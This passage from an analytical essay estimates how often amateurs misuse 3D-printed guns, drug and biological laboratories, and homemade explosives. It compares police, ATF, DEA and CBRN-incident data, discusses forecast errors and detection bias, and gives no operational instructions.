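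The Justice Department's summary of the findings cited "nearly 1,700 connected homicides", but ATF's own figure is 1,692 "homicide-related" offences, which include attempted homicides. ATF's appendix lists 343 of the guns under attempted homicide, which leaves about 1,350. Even for those, ATF's count relies on the offence that police entered on a form when they reported the gun, which doesn't establish that the gun fired the fatal shot. Another 4,106 guns had links to other violent crimes. Nearly three-quarters of the total came under four headings that involve no violence: possession of a weapon, possession by a felon, a general weapons offence and a gun "under investigation".

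The best American figures for printed guns alone come from Everytown for Gun Safety, a gun control advocacy group that collects data from city police departments. WUFT's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* reported that police in the 20 cities that could supply five years of data recovered 32 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024, an average increase of almost 80% a year. In New York City alone, the number rose from 33 in 2023 to 123 in 2024. But the United States has nearly 18,000 police departments, according to The Daily Record's *Gun safety advocates warn of surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons in US* (2025). Cities that keep separate records of printed guns may also be the ones that find the most.

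New York also shows that the number of ghost guns seized can be a misleading measure of printed guns. Its police had seized 199 ghost guns of all kinds by 10 August 2026, down from 304 at the same point in 2024, according to Kriegstein (2026), in *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak*. The 199 were about 6% of the more than 3,200 guns they had taken that year. Although total ghost gun seizures had fallen, the police said that they were still finding more printed guns. Guns made from kits have become scarcer. Everytown (2025) found that recoveries of guns from one kit maker, Polymer80, fell 43% between 2022 and 2024 across the cities it studied.

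| Source | Place and period | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATF | United States, 2017–2023 | All privately made firearms, including conversion devices | 92,702 |
| New York police | New York City, 1 January to 10 August 2026 | Ghost guns of all kinds | 199 |
| Everytown | 20 US cities, 2024 | Printed guns | 325 |
| Schaufelbühl and colleagues | Worldwide, 2014 to August 2023 | Publicly reported cases | 186 |
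| Dass | Worldwide, 2013 to August 2025 | Publicly reported cases | 325 |

Police in 20 American cities recovered 325 printed guns in 2024. Dass found 325 cases worldwide over more than 12 years, beginning in 2013. The matching numbers are a coincidence, and one case can involve many guns, but the comparison gives an idea of how much is missing from the public reports.

### Other countries in 2026

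Recent reports from outside the United States show that people are still making these guns, but the reports rarely include a usable count. In one week of October 2026, New Zealand police seized 67 illegal firearms and 1,489 printed parts in a joint operation with Australian agencies, according to News Wire's *39 arrested, 67 guns seized in NZ trans-Tasman firearms crackdown* (2026). The report doesn't specify how many of the 67 were printed. In a Canterbury raid that week, which may be included in those figures, police found hundreds of printed parts but only five working printed guns, according to New Zealand Police's *One before the courts after hundreds of illegal 3D printed firearms* (2026).

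Knauth (2026), in *Polizeigewerkschaft besorgt über Waffen aus 3D-Drucker*, reported on 1 December that a spokesman for the German police union GdP had described printed guns as a growing phenomenon across the country. The spokesman mentioned recent finds in two states, one of them "a whole arsenal" in the home of a man previously unknown to police, but gave no national number. British evidence also tends to come one case at a time, as in the National Crime Agency's *Armourer who built 3D printed sub-machine gun jailed*, about a man sentenced to 13 years and eight months. Reports like these can't show whether crime with printed guns is rising in either country, or how fast.

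### The best-known killings

On 9 October 2019 a far-right gunman tried and failed to force his way into a synagogue in Halle, in eastern Germany, and killed two people nearby. *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism* calls this the first terrorist attack with guns that had printed components, and says that a malfunction of the gunman's homemade submachine gun reduced the number of casualties. Schaufelbühl and colleagues disagree and use Halle as a warning about news reports, because several outlets first said that he had fired partly printed guns in the attack and later corrected their articles. Both accounts would make sense if he owned guns with printed parts but fired only others. Until that is settled, a count of deaths from printed guns should be given with and without Halle.

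The killing of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, is a much clearer case. A gunman shot him in Manhattan in December 2024 with a homemade gun that had a printed frame and silencer, according to Everytown's *Printing Violence* (2025). Luigi Mangione pleaded guilty on 14 August 2026 to federal stalking charges over the killing. AP's *A timeline of Luigi Mangione's criminal cases* (2026) listed his federal sentencing for 18 December and a separate trial on state murder charges for 8 September. In early December, AP (2026) reported that Mangione had apologised for the killing in a court filing and was awaiting his federal sentence.

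Other, less famous shootings have done less harm. *Printing Violence* mentions a 16-year-old in Des Moines, Iowa, whom prosecutors charged with attempted murder in 2024 for allegedly shooting someone with a printed gun. In Utica, New York, a 14-year-old allegedly fired a printed gun and hit a house and a car. Police then found a 16-year-old nearby who was making printed guns to sell.

The number of deaths depends partly on whether shootings with conversion devices count. Dass lists fatal shootings in South Carolina and New Jersey that killed three people in all, in which teenagers allegedly used guns fitted with such devices. Dass doesn't say whether the devices were printed. Even if they were, the guns were conventional, and the shooters could have killed people without the extra part. It would be wrong to treat these as deaths from printed guns, although a printed conversion device can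 make an ordinary gun more dangerous.

### From possession to mass harm

These sources make it possible to follow printed guns from the workshop to the worst outcome, although some of the stages have no number.

| Stage | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| People who have printed a gun | Unknown |
| Publicly reported cases worldwide | 186 to August 2023 in one collection, 325 to August 2025 in another |
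| Cases linked to terrorism | About 25 of 165 |
| Cases in which someone fired a gun | 8 of 186, and 8 of 80 among people aged 24 or under |
| Deliberate shootings at people | Unknown, but at least a few |
| Deaths | At least 1, or 3 if Halle counts; the true total is unknown |
| Attacks that killed 100 or more people | None known |

No attack with a printed gun has come close to mass harm. The deadliest case anyone attributes to printed components is the Halle attack, which killed two people. But this is weak evidence about printed guns in particular, because no lone attacker has killed 100 people with guns of any kind. In the deadliest such shooting, on the Norwegian island of Utøya in 2011, the gunman killed 69 people with conventional weapons.

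How often people fire these guns is more informative. Someone fired a gun in about 4% of the cases that Schaufelbühl and colleagues collected, and in 10% of the cases involving young people. According to ATF's *Protecting America from Trafficked Firearms*, police had linked about 6% of all recovered and traced crime guns in the United States to at least one shooting. The comparison is rough because the ATF figure is a share of guns while the others are shares of cases, and because newspapers are more likely to report a shooting than an arrest without one. Still, these figures give no evidence that people who print guns are far more or far less violent than other people whose guns end up with the police.

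### Shares of printers, crime guns and killings

The ideal denominator for claims about what amateurs will do with a new tool is the number of people who own it. *Printing Violence* reports that reliable printers for beginners cost as little as $250, and that the whole 3D-printing industry took in $21.9 billion in 2024, up from about $4 billion in 2013. Neither figure gives the number of printers in homes, and the revenue includes industrial machines, materials and services.

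Reported cases are rare, even on a cautious guess at the number of printer owners. If only a million people owned a suitable printer, Dass's 325 cases would amount to about one owner in 3,000 over more than 12 years. The true number of owners is probably higher, which would lower the rate, but including unreported cases would raise it. Another possible denominator is the number of downloads, and one popular site claims more than 15,000 for a single hybrid pistol design. But one person can download a file many times, and many people who download it never print it.

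Printed guns are still a small share of crime guns. Everytown's wider dataset contains 349,322 guns that police recovered in about 50 cities from 2020 to 2024, or roughly 70,000 a year. Only 20 of those cities have figures for printed guns. If those 20 cities accounted for a third of the yearly total, their 325 printed guns would be about 1.4% of the crime guns they recovered in 2024. Privately made firearms of all kinds were about 4% of the nearly 1.3 million guns that police asked ATF to trace in 2022 and 2023.

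The share of killings is harder to estimate. Everytown's *Polymer 80 Ghost Guns Recovered by Law Enforcement in 43 US Cities* (2025) reports that nearly 130 people a day die from gunshots in the United States, or about 47,000 a year. More than half of those deaths are suicides, so there are roughly 20,000 gun homicides a year. ATF's tables link about 390 privately made firearms a year to completed homicides in 2022 and 2023, equal to around 2% of gun homicides. The true share is probably higher, since police don't report every gun they find.

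There is no such figure for printed guns, but the data allow a rough guess. About 1.4% of the privately made firearms that police reported in 2022 and 2023 were linked to a completed homicide. If the same was true of the 325 printed guns from Everytown's 20 cities, about five were linked to a killing in 2024. The press has made one killing with a printed gun famous, so there may well have been others that few people outside the local police heard about. Five is also small next to the thousands of gun homicides in American cities every year.

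### A forecast from 2019

The yearly counts show how far off a prediction from a base rate can be. Schaufelbühl and colleagues found fewer than ten cases a year worldwide through 2020. At the end of 2019, someone predicting nine cases a year, the highest rate consistent with the record up to then, would have expected about 24 cases between January 2021 and August 2023. The researchers found at least 123. *Printing Violence* calculates from the same study that there were 13 times as many cases in 2020–2022 as in the three years before.

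Chance can't explain a gap that large. The forecast would have failed because it assumed a constant rate while the technology was changing. More reliable designs such as the FGC-9 appeared, and enthusiasts found new places to exchange files after YouTube and Reddit restricted them. Part of the increase came from better reporting, since police published more about these cases from 2021 and journalists paid more attention. The researchers also began searching only in 2021, and older reports may have been harder to find by then. But the tenfold rise in Everytown's 20 cities is based on police records, which suggests much of the growth was real.

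A forecaster could instead have assumed that growth would continue. The ATF figures for all privately made firearms are good for testing that assumption because they cover seven full years. In the table, the "no change" forecast repeats the 2019 figure, and the "same growth" forecast continues the 2017 to 2019 average of about 91% growth a year.

| Year | Guns recovered and reported | "No change" forecast | "Same growth" forecast |
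|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | | |
| 2018 | 2,648 | | |
| 2019 | 5,926 | | |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 5,926 | 11,300 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 5,926 | 21,600 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 5,926 | 41,100 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,926 | 78,400 |

A forecast of continued growth would have worked well for two years, but by 2023 it would have been almost three times too high, and a forecast of no change would have been nearly five times too low. Growth stopped almost completely in 2023. Starting in August 2022, a federal rule treated many gun kits as firearms, requiring serial numbers and background checks. Several states and cities had also passed laws or sued manufacturers. Everytown credits these measures for the fall in kit guns, but it campaigned for them and so has an interest in saying they worked.

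The number of printed guns may not level off the same way. A kit comes from a company that a government can regulate or sue, whereas anyone with the file and a printer can make a frame at home. Everytown thinks the shortage of kits is one reason more people have turned to printing. If so, a forecast for printed guns would have been too low because of the same rule that made one forecast too high.

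This would have been hard to predict precisely in 2019, but there were signs that the old rate would not last. According to *Printing Violence*, people began sharing gun designs much more quickly in 2019, before the rise in police cases. A careful forecaster could have watched the number of new designs, their reliability and the price of printers, and forecast a range wide enough to include both a flat rate and several years of rapid growth. The base rate from years when a tool barely worked is a poor guide to how often people will misuse it once it works well.

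### Whether killings rose in step

The forecast was wrong about possession, but we can't infer from this that it would have been as wrong about deaths, which matter more for claims about mass harm.

Among privately made firearms as a whole, the number linked to homicides rose almost as fast as the number recovered. ATF's appendix lists about 730 homicide-related guns for 2017–2021 and about 960 for 2022–2023. The yearly average rose from about 146 to 480, a 3.3-fold increase, while recoveries increased 3.6-fold. The share of recovered guns linked to homicides fell only slightly, from 1.9% to 1.8%.

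That stability is useful for the expected-count formula. The number of people with a privately made gun was evidently very hard to forecast, but a forecaster could have used the 2021 figure for the share of those guns that police linked to a homicide with little error. The stability also bears on the disagreement between Ord's and Amodei's arguments. If guns that were cheaper and easier to make had reached people who were much more violent than earlier owners, the share linked to a homicide should have risen. Instead, the new owners seem to have been about as dangerous as the earlier ones, even though the share of owners under 25 rose from 33% to 39%.

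This result has two limitations. The figures cover only guns that came to the attention of police, so they can't show whether violence became more or less common among people who make guns lawfully and don't come to the attention of police. Police were also learning to recognise privately made firearms during these years. If they had always examined guns from homicides closely but used to overlook many from minor offences, better training would have added mostly minor cases, which could have hidden a real increase in violence.

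No one has published a yearly count of deaths from 3D-printed guns alone, so it is impossible to say whether deaths rose in proportion to the tenfold increase in recoveries. The few known killings are compatible with either a proportional rise from almost nothing or a much slower one.

Total gun violence did not rise as printed guns became more common. Everytown notes that gun homicides and recoveries of crime guns declined while recoveries of printed guns increased. New York had record-low shootings in the first part of 2026 while its police found more printed guns. Many other things affect the number of shootings, so this doesn't show that printed guns are harmless. Where printed guns only replace bought or stolen ones, killings with them don't add to total deaths.

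## Counting misuse of home laboratories

Home laboratories have a longer and more varied record of misuse than printed guns. Thousands of amateurs have made illegal drugs, and two men with a homemade bomb killed 168 people. Attempts to use toxins and pathogens are rare and have mostly hurt nobody, and no attack by a hobby biologist is publicly known. The four kinds of laboratory need separate counts because a single rate would be badly wrong for each.

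### Drug laboratories

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has tracked illegal drug labs for decades. DEA (2024) reported that authorities seized 23,700 methamphetamine labs in the United States in 2004 and 60 in 2023. An earlier rise was almost as sharp. Drug Policy Facts' *Growth of Clandestine Drug Laboratories in the US* quotes a Justice Department document on how many lab clean-ups the DEA paid for each year. The local broadcaster FOX 17 gives a figure for 2019 from a DEA assessment.

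| Year | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 (fiscal year) | about 400 | Drug-lab clean-ups paid for by the DEA |
| 2001 (fiscal year) | more than 6,400 | Drug-lab clean-ups paid for by the DEA |
| 2004 | about 23,700 | Methamphetamine labs seized |
| 2019 | 890 | Methamphetamine labs seized |
| 2023 | 60 | Methamphetamine labs seized |

The first two rows can't be compared directly with the others, because the DEA did not pay for every clean-up. The maps in the DEA's *Methamphetamine Lab Incidents* count dumped waste and finds of chemicals or glassware as well as labs, and the 2004 figure may too.

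Even if only half of the 23,700 were real labs, police found one for every 25,000 Americans in a single year. The 70 American printed-gun cases that Schaufelbühl and colleagues collected over almost ten years amount to one for every five million people. Detection explains part of that gap, since drug labs smell, catch fire and leave waste, and police were searching hard for them. But trained chemists can't have run more than a small share of so many labs, so large numbers of amateurs evidently learned to do illegal chemistry when it paid and others could show them how. The counts don't give a success rate, though, because nobody recorded how many people tried and gave up.

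The fall since 2004 has little to do with skill. Congress restricted retail sales of an important ingredient in 2006, and Mexican producers took over the market. According to DEA, nearly all the methamphetamine sold in the United States now comes from Mexico, and it is purer and more potent than it used to be. Regional drug task forces still seized about 5,000 labs in 2012, six years after the restrictions, but only 34 in 2023, which suggests that competition from imports, another case of substitution, caused much of the fall. An estimate of how many Americans could make the drug would be hundreds of times lower if it were based on the 60 labs of 2023 rather than the figure for 2004.

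Europe still has many labs. According to *Drug supply, production and precursors* (2026), a report by the EU's drugs agency (EUDA), member states dismantled 252 methamphetamine labs, 110 amphetamine labs, 63 sites making synthetic cathinones (a family of stimulants) and 59 MDMA labs in 2024. Czechia alone accounted for 184 of the methamphetamine labs, or about 1.7 per 100,000 people, more than 90 times the American rate in 2023. Differences in skill at chemistry can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

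Not all of these 484 European labs were run by amateurs. EUDA distinguishes smaller sites, which probably supply local buyers, from larger ones that also supply markets outside the EU. The larger sites are mostly in Belgium and the Netherlands and more likely to belong to criminal organisations with far more than five members. The agency doesn't say how many sites are in each group. It also warns that gaps in the data make it hard to tell whether production is growing, so the rise in MDMA labs from 36 in 2023 to 59 in 2024 could partly reflect better policing. All but one of the cathinone sites made a single drug, which fits the earlier point that drug makers benefit from repeating one process.

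Drug labs also provide a little evidence about motive. If one lab in 10,000 had belonged to someone who went on to attack the public with a homemade poison, the labs seized in 2004 alone would have accounted for two or three such attackers. There is no known case of an American drug maker using drug-making skills to kill 100 people, and any such case would have been famous. A drug maker who poisoned one or two people could more easily have escaped notice. The police had also already stopped everyone in this count. So the record is good evidence that very few drug makers turn to mass murder, but weaker evidence about smaller crimes.

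### Homemade explosives

ATF collects reports of explosives incidents as well as reports of recovered guns. Its US Bomb Data Center receives well over 10,000 reports in a typical year, most of them about suspicious packages, threats, or finds of fireworks and old munitions. Far fewer are about bombings, in which someone sets off a device with criminal intent. ATF counted 251 bombings in 2019 and 428 in 2020.

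Many bombers aren't trying to kill anyone. In 2020, for example, thieves blew up dozens of cash machines in Philadelphia. Terrorists often fail to kill people. Righetti calculated from the Global Terrorism Database that only 11% of terrorist attacks in the United States, and about 25% in Europe, killed anyone. Those figures cover every kind of weapon, and some attackers meant only to damage property.

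The exception is the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City on 19 April 1995, which killed 168 people. Timothy McVeigh and Terry Nichols built the truck bomb themselves. Both had served in the army, McVeigh as a gunner, but neither had worked professionally with explosives, and no state or large organisation supported them. They were therefore amateurs in the sense used here, and their attack was well above the threshold for mass harm.

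The bombing shows that amateurs can cause mass harm with something they have made. Two of them did so decades before anyone could ask an AI model for help. How often this happens is still uncertain. At about 300 bombings a year, roughly the recent level, the United States would have had some 9,000 since 1995, one of which killed at least 100 people. The true share is probably lower, because bombings were more common in the 1990s and starting the count in the year of the worst attack makes such attacks look more frequent than they are.

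No homemade bomb in the United States has killed ten or more people since then, although several bombers clearly wanted to kill many. The two students who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 planned to kill hundreds with bombs, but their main bombs failed and they murdered 13 people with guns. The Boston Marathon bombs killed three people in 2013. Ted Kaczynski, the former mathematics professor known as the Unabomber, killed three people with 16 bombs over 17 years.

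The 2011 attacks in Norway allow an unusually direct comparison between bombs and guns, because one man used both on the same day. His car bomb in Oslo, which was the harder part of the plan and took months to prepare, killed eight people. He then killed 69 people in a shooting on Utøya.

Outside the United States, at least one other person acting without an organisation has killed more than 100 people with explosives. In March 2001, Jin Ruchao bombed several apartment buildings in Shijiazhuang, in northern China, killing 108 people by the official count. Some residents doubted that one man could have done it. Chinese courts also convicted the people who illegally made and sold the explosives, so the case is better evidence of the harm a lone attacker can do than of what an amateur can make.

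Small groups backed by organisations have killed more people than most lone bombers. Four men killed 52 people on London's transport system in July 2005 using homemade bombs, but at least two of them had trained in Pakistan and had links to al-Qaeda. Counting this as an amateur attack would overstate how much harm people can do without help.

Deaths from terrorist bombings are spread very unevenly across attacks. The Oklahoma City bombing killed more people than all later terrorist bombings in the United States combined. An analyst who looked only at typical bombings would conclude that they kill at most one person, and would miss most of the harm.

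### Attempts to get toxins and pathogens

Righetti took one of his attempt rates from the Violent Non-State Actor CBRN database. He also used the database to estimate how often people who try to get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons succeed.

| Who tried, and for what | Attempts | Acquisitions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, any CBRN weapon | 581 | 263 | 45% |
| Individuals, any CBRN weapon | 82 | 21 | 26% |
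| Anyone, biological agents | 130 | 26 | 20% |
| Individuals, biological agents | 48 | 10 | 21% |

Individuals succeeded less often than others overall, but about as often with biological agents. Subtracting the rows from one another gives the separate rates. With chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, individuals succeeded in 11 of 34 attempts (32%) and everyone else, presumably mostly groups, in 226 of 417 (54%). With biological agents, individuals succeeded in 10 of 48 attempts (21%) and everyone else in 16 of 82 (20%).

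An organisation's money and staff could still help with biology. Groups may have tried to get more difficult agents than individuals did, which would hide any advantage they had. The individuals also made only 48 attempts, so their true success rate could easily be anywhere from about 12% to 34%.

The "biological" category includes toxins, which are poisons produced by living things and do not spread from person to person. Righetti counted 13 cases since 1993 that involved other biological agents, which suggests that most of the 130 attempts were for toxins. The 21% success rate is therefore mainly evidence about toxins, and shouldn't be used to estimate an amateur's chance of obtaining a contagious pathogen.

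Righetti thinks the database probably overstates success, because an attempt that fails early is less likely to become known. But he notes that ordinary biological equipment may be easier to get than the closely watched chemicals that some of the attempts involved. He also cites a history of bioterrorism by W. Seth Carus, which found that eight of the 14 terrorists or groups interested in biological weapons in the 20th century acquired them. That is 57%, almost three times the share in the database, and Righetti thinks it is too high. Counting two more failures would lower it to 50%.

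People who acquire an agent may also never hurt anyone with it. In 2018, German police arrested a man in Cologne who had produced the toxin ricin for an Islamist attack, and a court later sentenced him to ten years in prison. He had got further than most people in the database, but nobody was hurt. The 21% can't be used as the last factor in the expected-count formula, the share of attempts that cause mass harm, because it measures a much earlier step.

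Records of attacks give a better idea of the later steps. The Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 attacks from 1970 to 2019. Only 38 involved biological weapons, fewer than one a year. None of the 38 killed as many as 100 people, and no one outside a government is known to have killed that many with a toxin or pathogen.

A third database, Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN), had 107 biological incidents in its 2017 version, nearly three times as many as the Global Terrorism Database. It covers a shorter period but includes plots and attempts to get a weapon as well as attacks. About 17% of the incidents involved private motives such as a grudge or a delusion, which are most common among people acting alone. Only 11 small incidents had occurred since 2012, so there was no sign of a rapid rise as laboratory equipment became cheaper.

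The three databases follow different rules, so their figures cannot be treated as successive stages from attempt to attack. For example, there are 38 attacks but only 26 acquisitions, which would be impossible if both figures came from the same list. In all three databases, attempts are rare and large numbers of casualties are much rarer. Each leaves out some crimes, such as private poisonings with no political aim. False alarms, which are common with ricin, can also distort any count based on news reports.

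#### An amateur plot to kill almost everyone

One early case matches Ord's warning unusually well. In 1972, two college students in Chicago led a small group called RISE that wanted to kill most of humanity with biological agents and repopulate the Earth with people who shared its environmental beliefs. Some recruits went to the authorities, the two leaders fled to Cuba, and nobody was hurt.

RISE shows that amateurs with omnicidal motives exist. It also shows that their plans can end when they seek help, because they have to tell someone what they intend to do. Attackers who work alone often talk too. Righetti cites two studies of lone terrorists in which 21% and 26% revealed details of their intended attack, and another in which 76% leaked information of some kind. The figures differ so much because the studies counted different things as leaks, and vague threats are far more common than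 disclosed plans.

But talking doesn't always lead to a quick arrest. Righetti also cites research in which lone attackers went an average of 1,900 days, more than five years, between their first preparations and their arrest, compared with 370 days for members of terrorist groups. Righetti notes that it is unclear how much illegal activity the loners engaged in during that time. If many of them did little for years and then acted, the average overstates how well they avoided the police.

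### Hobby biology and unlicensed laboratories

Hobby biologists work at home or in community laboratories, which are shared workspaces open to people without the backing of a university or company. There is no publicly known case of someone using a community laboratory to attack people. That is reassuring, but we can't calculate a reliable rate of misuse from it because nobody knows how many private laboratories exist. No federal or state law in the United States requires approval to open or operate a biological laboratory, according to *From Reedley to Las Vegas*, so there is no official register from which to count them.

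The number of investigations is a poor measure of misuse. In 2004, the artist Steve Kurtz called the emergency services in Buffalo, New York, after his wife died of heart failure. Police noticed laboratory equipment that he used in his art, and the FBI investigated him for bioterrorism. His bacteria were harmless, and prosecutors eventually charged him with mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained them. A judge dismissed the case in 2008. A database that recorded the original suspicion but not the outcome would wrongly count him as a bioterrorist.

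Two recent American cases that the press called "illegal biolabs" show how easily the same thing could happen now.

#### Reedley

In late 2022, a garden hose led to the discovery of an unlicensed laboratory in the small city of Reedley, California. Investigators from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found at least 20 infectious agents there, including HIV and tuberculosis, and a freezer labelled "Ebola", according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026). The discovery became national news in 2023 and prompted theories that China was developing biological weapons in rural America.

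In October 2023, prosecutors charged the operator, Jia Bei Zhu, with violating health regulations and making false statements, which had nothing to do with those theories, as Insurance Journal's *Owner of California Biolab Charged With Mislabeling, Lacking Permits* (2023) reported. In May 2026, a jury found Zhu guilty on all 12 counts of fraud, distributing misbranded medical devices and lying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Zhu's company had sold more than a million faulty Covid-19 tests for nearly $4 million, said the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California, in *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*. Most of the tests came from China, and the company had passed them off as American. The FDA, the CDC and the FBI concluded that the pathogens and laboratory animals were left over from a failed effort to make tests and posed no risk to humans.

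ABC30's *Illegal Reedley biolab connected to lab found at Las Vegas home* reports that a congressional inquiry in 2023 found that the CDC had refused to test any of the samples and that the FBI had closed its case early because it found no weapons of mass destruction. If the samples went untested, nobody can be sure what every container held, which weakens the finding that there was no risk. But this uncertainty is not evidence that anyone planned to use the contents. Prosecutors have not shown any intent to infect people, and the fraud gives an ordinary financial explanation for the laboratory.

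Zhu's lawyers asked for a new trial in October 2026. KMJ reported that the court had set 16 November for that motion and 14 December for sentencing. A new trial could change the verdict on fraud, but none of the charges concern biological weapons.

Reedley isn't a good example of amateur biology either, because it was a business with too many employees to count as an amateur group. The staff did lack training. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California, they had previously been mobile-phone salespeople, supermarket workers, childcare workers and stay-at-home parents. But they seem to have spent their time repackaging imported tests, so their failure to make their own is weak evidence of what a determined amateur could do.

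#### Las Vegas

On 31 January 2026, police and federal agents searched a Las Vegas house owned by Zhu and found laboratory equipment and biological material in the garage. KTNV's *Inside the Las Vegas biolab* reports FBI results showing that most of the items were consistent with parts for medical test kits. Others were vaccine components and old influenza samples. Genetic sequencing showed that the influenza was not a new or engineered variant, and the FBI saw no sign of a continuing threat to public health.

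Investigators didn't establish why the material was there. They suggested it might have been left over from Zhu's work in Reedley or from an abandoned plan to open a medical laboratory in Las Vegas. Some samples carried patients' details from local medical facilities, which raised the possibility of fraud. The head of the FBI's Las Vegas office said there was no legitimate reason to keep such material in a private home. Even if that is right, storing material improperly is a very different crime from planning to hurt people with it.

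Federal prosecutors charged the property manager, Ori Solomon, with possessing guns that his immigration status barred him from owning. They later dropped the case "in the interests of justice" after reviewing the evidence and new information from Solomon, according to *Feds drop case against man arrested in Las Vegas biolab investigation* (2026). They could still refile the charge. Solomon also still faced a county charge for improper disposal of hazardous waste, KTNV reported in *Federal charges for property manager connected to Las Vegas illegal biolab dropped*. Neither charge alleged that he tried to infect anyone.

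Counting Reedley and Las Vegas as two attempts to make biological weapons would raise Righetti's 13 cases since 1993 to 15, an increase of 15%. Both additions would be mistakes, and they wouldn't be independent, since the same man owned the material in both places. With so few genuine cases, miscounting a couple of dramatic news stories can noticeably change the rate.

Some cases remain unclear for months. In July 2026, federal agents and hazardous-materials crews examined a home in Irvine, California, after someone reported a chemical smell. Robles (2026) reports in *Hazmat response tied to teen’s garage lab in Irvine, California* that a teenager's garage laboratory had led to a similar response in the same neighbourhood earlier that year. An emergency response is evidence that officials were worried, but a case should be counted as misuse only if investigators find that someone intended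 harm or took a step towards it.

### Why the best-known attacks were not by amateurs

The 2001 anthrax letters and Aum Shinrikyo's attacks come up in almost every discussion of whether amateurs could cause mass harm, although neither seems to have been the work of amateurs.

The anthrax letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, had sent them alone. Ivins had worked on anthrax for decades and had access to it through his job. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A 2011 review by the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. If the FBI was right, the attack shows what a trained insider could do with institutional equipment. Otherwise, the attacker's training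 is unknown, and the case can't be used as evidence about amateurs.

Righetti includes Ivins among "lone wolves", a category he defines by the number of people involved and their independence from states and terrorist organisations. That is reasonable for his purpose, because his model has a separate group for people with doctorates in laboratory biology. But figures for lone attackers aren't necessarily figures for amateurs. Including Ivins in a count of American deaths from biological attacks by lone actors could add all the deaths from the deadliest case, which a count restricted to amateurs would leave out.

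Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of members, and many more than five people worked on its weapons. It spent about $60 million on them in today's money, out of a total wealth of between $500 million and $2 billion, according to estimates that Righetti cites. His model assumes that an individual without expert training would have between $10,000 and $1 million to spend, so Aum spent about 60 times the top of that range.

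The cult's two major nerve-gas attacks, in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed 22 people and injured thousands. Aum also tried repeatedly to use biological agents, but those attempts caused no known deaths. A month after the subway attack, McVeigh and Nichols killed more than seven times as many people as the two nerve-gas attacks combined, with a tiny fraction of the money and no scientific staff.

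Thorstad and others see Aum as a reason to doubt that amateurs could carry out bioterrorism, because if a rich organisation with scientists failed, an untrained loner is even less likely to succeed. That argument has some force for the 1990s but is weaker today, because Aum made avoidable mistakes and laboratory methods have improved a great deal since then. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed, however, thought that Aum and Kaczynski might have pursued contagious viruses if modern biology had been available to them. Kaczynski is closer than Aum to the person Ord and Amodei have in mind, because he worked alone for 17 years with whatever he could make in a cabin.

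## Correcting for cases that are hidden, missed or overcounted

The counts so far include only the cases that someone noticed and recorded. The detection probability for a given kind of case is the chance that such a case is recorded. If it is 10%, ten recorded cases correspond to about 100 real ones. But records also contain hoaxes, replicas and events entered twice, so a correction can lower a count as well as raise it.

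### From an act to a dataset

A researcher can count a case only if someone notices it, identifies it correctly, reports it to whoever keeps the records and makes it public, and the researcher then finds it. If 70% of the remaining cases got through each of these five steps, only 17% of all cases would reach the dataset.

Police often find printed guns only because they are investigating something else. In November 2026, police in Wellington found one, along with a kilo of methamphetamine, at the end of a drug investigation that had lasted almost a year (New Zealand Police, *Two arrested following seizure of Class A drugs, cash, gold, cars*, 2026). A week earlier, officers pursuing a smuggling network in Canterbury had found another alongside ten kilograms of cocaine (New Zealand Police, *Cocaine, MDMA and ketamine seized in major blow to organised crime*, 2026). Someone who prints a gun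 and commits no other crime is much less likely to come to police attention, so the recorded cases probably overstate how often owners of printed guns commit other crimes. Unlicensed laboratories are also discovered by accident. Righetti notes that officials found the one in Reedley because of a building violation, without knowing that it was a biological laboratory.

An officer then has to recognise the gun as printed and report it. ATF learns about many guns when police ask it to trace them from the manufacturer to the first buyer. Police choose which guns to trace for their own reasons, and ATF warns that the traced guns "do not constitute a random sample". They leave out some guns used in crime and include some that were not. ATF does consider the data representative for places where police have a comprehensive tracing policy. A trend within one such city is therefore more reliable than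 a national trend, because the national count can rise simply because more police forces start requesting traces.

Terrorist plots can go uncounted at the same step. State and local police in the United States do not have to tell the federal government about a crime that seems ideologically motivated if they deal with it themselves, according to the FBI and Department of Homeland Security (DHS) report *Strategic Intelligence Assessment and Data on Domestic Terrorism* (2022). If a county police force arrests someone with bomb parts and a manifesto, and local prosecutors bring the charges, the case may never enter the federal figures. DHS tries to find such cases by posting intelligence officers to centres where agencies share information, and by searching public sources.

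Even a case that police record properly may never become public. The share that does depends partly on press freedom, according to Schaufelbühl and colleagues. About 5% of their 186 cases, or roughly nine, came from private conversations with forensic and firearms experts. Unpublished cases therefore exist, but we can't estimate how many from these nine, because the researchers heard only from the experts they happened to contact.

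Finally, some cases are missed during the search. Schaufelbühl and colleagues searched mainly in European languages and only on web pages covered by ordinary search engines. They found no cases in Africa, four in South America and ten in Asia, while North America, Europe and Oceania accounted for 92% of the total. They say this pattern could reflect which countries' media they were able to find. The count of zero for Africa is therefore very weak evidence that nobody there prints guns.

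### How counts come out too high

The October 2026 raid in Canterbury, New Zealand, shows how easily people can exaggerate a count. The Otago Daily Times' *‘Consequences could be devastating’* (2026) carried the headline "Hundreds of 3D-printed guns seized in police raid". The police had announced a cache of more than 300 "firearms, parts, and ammunition", which included five fully working printed guns. The table shows the different numbers a researcher could take from the list New Zealand Police published.

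| What the researcher counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Cases | 1 |
| Fully working printed guns | 5 |
| Charges of unlawfully possessing a pistol | 7 |
| Printed receivers, the part that houses a gun's mechanism | 50 |
| Printed parts of all kinds | 358 |

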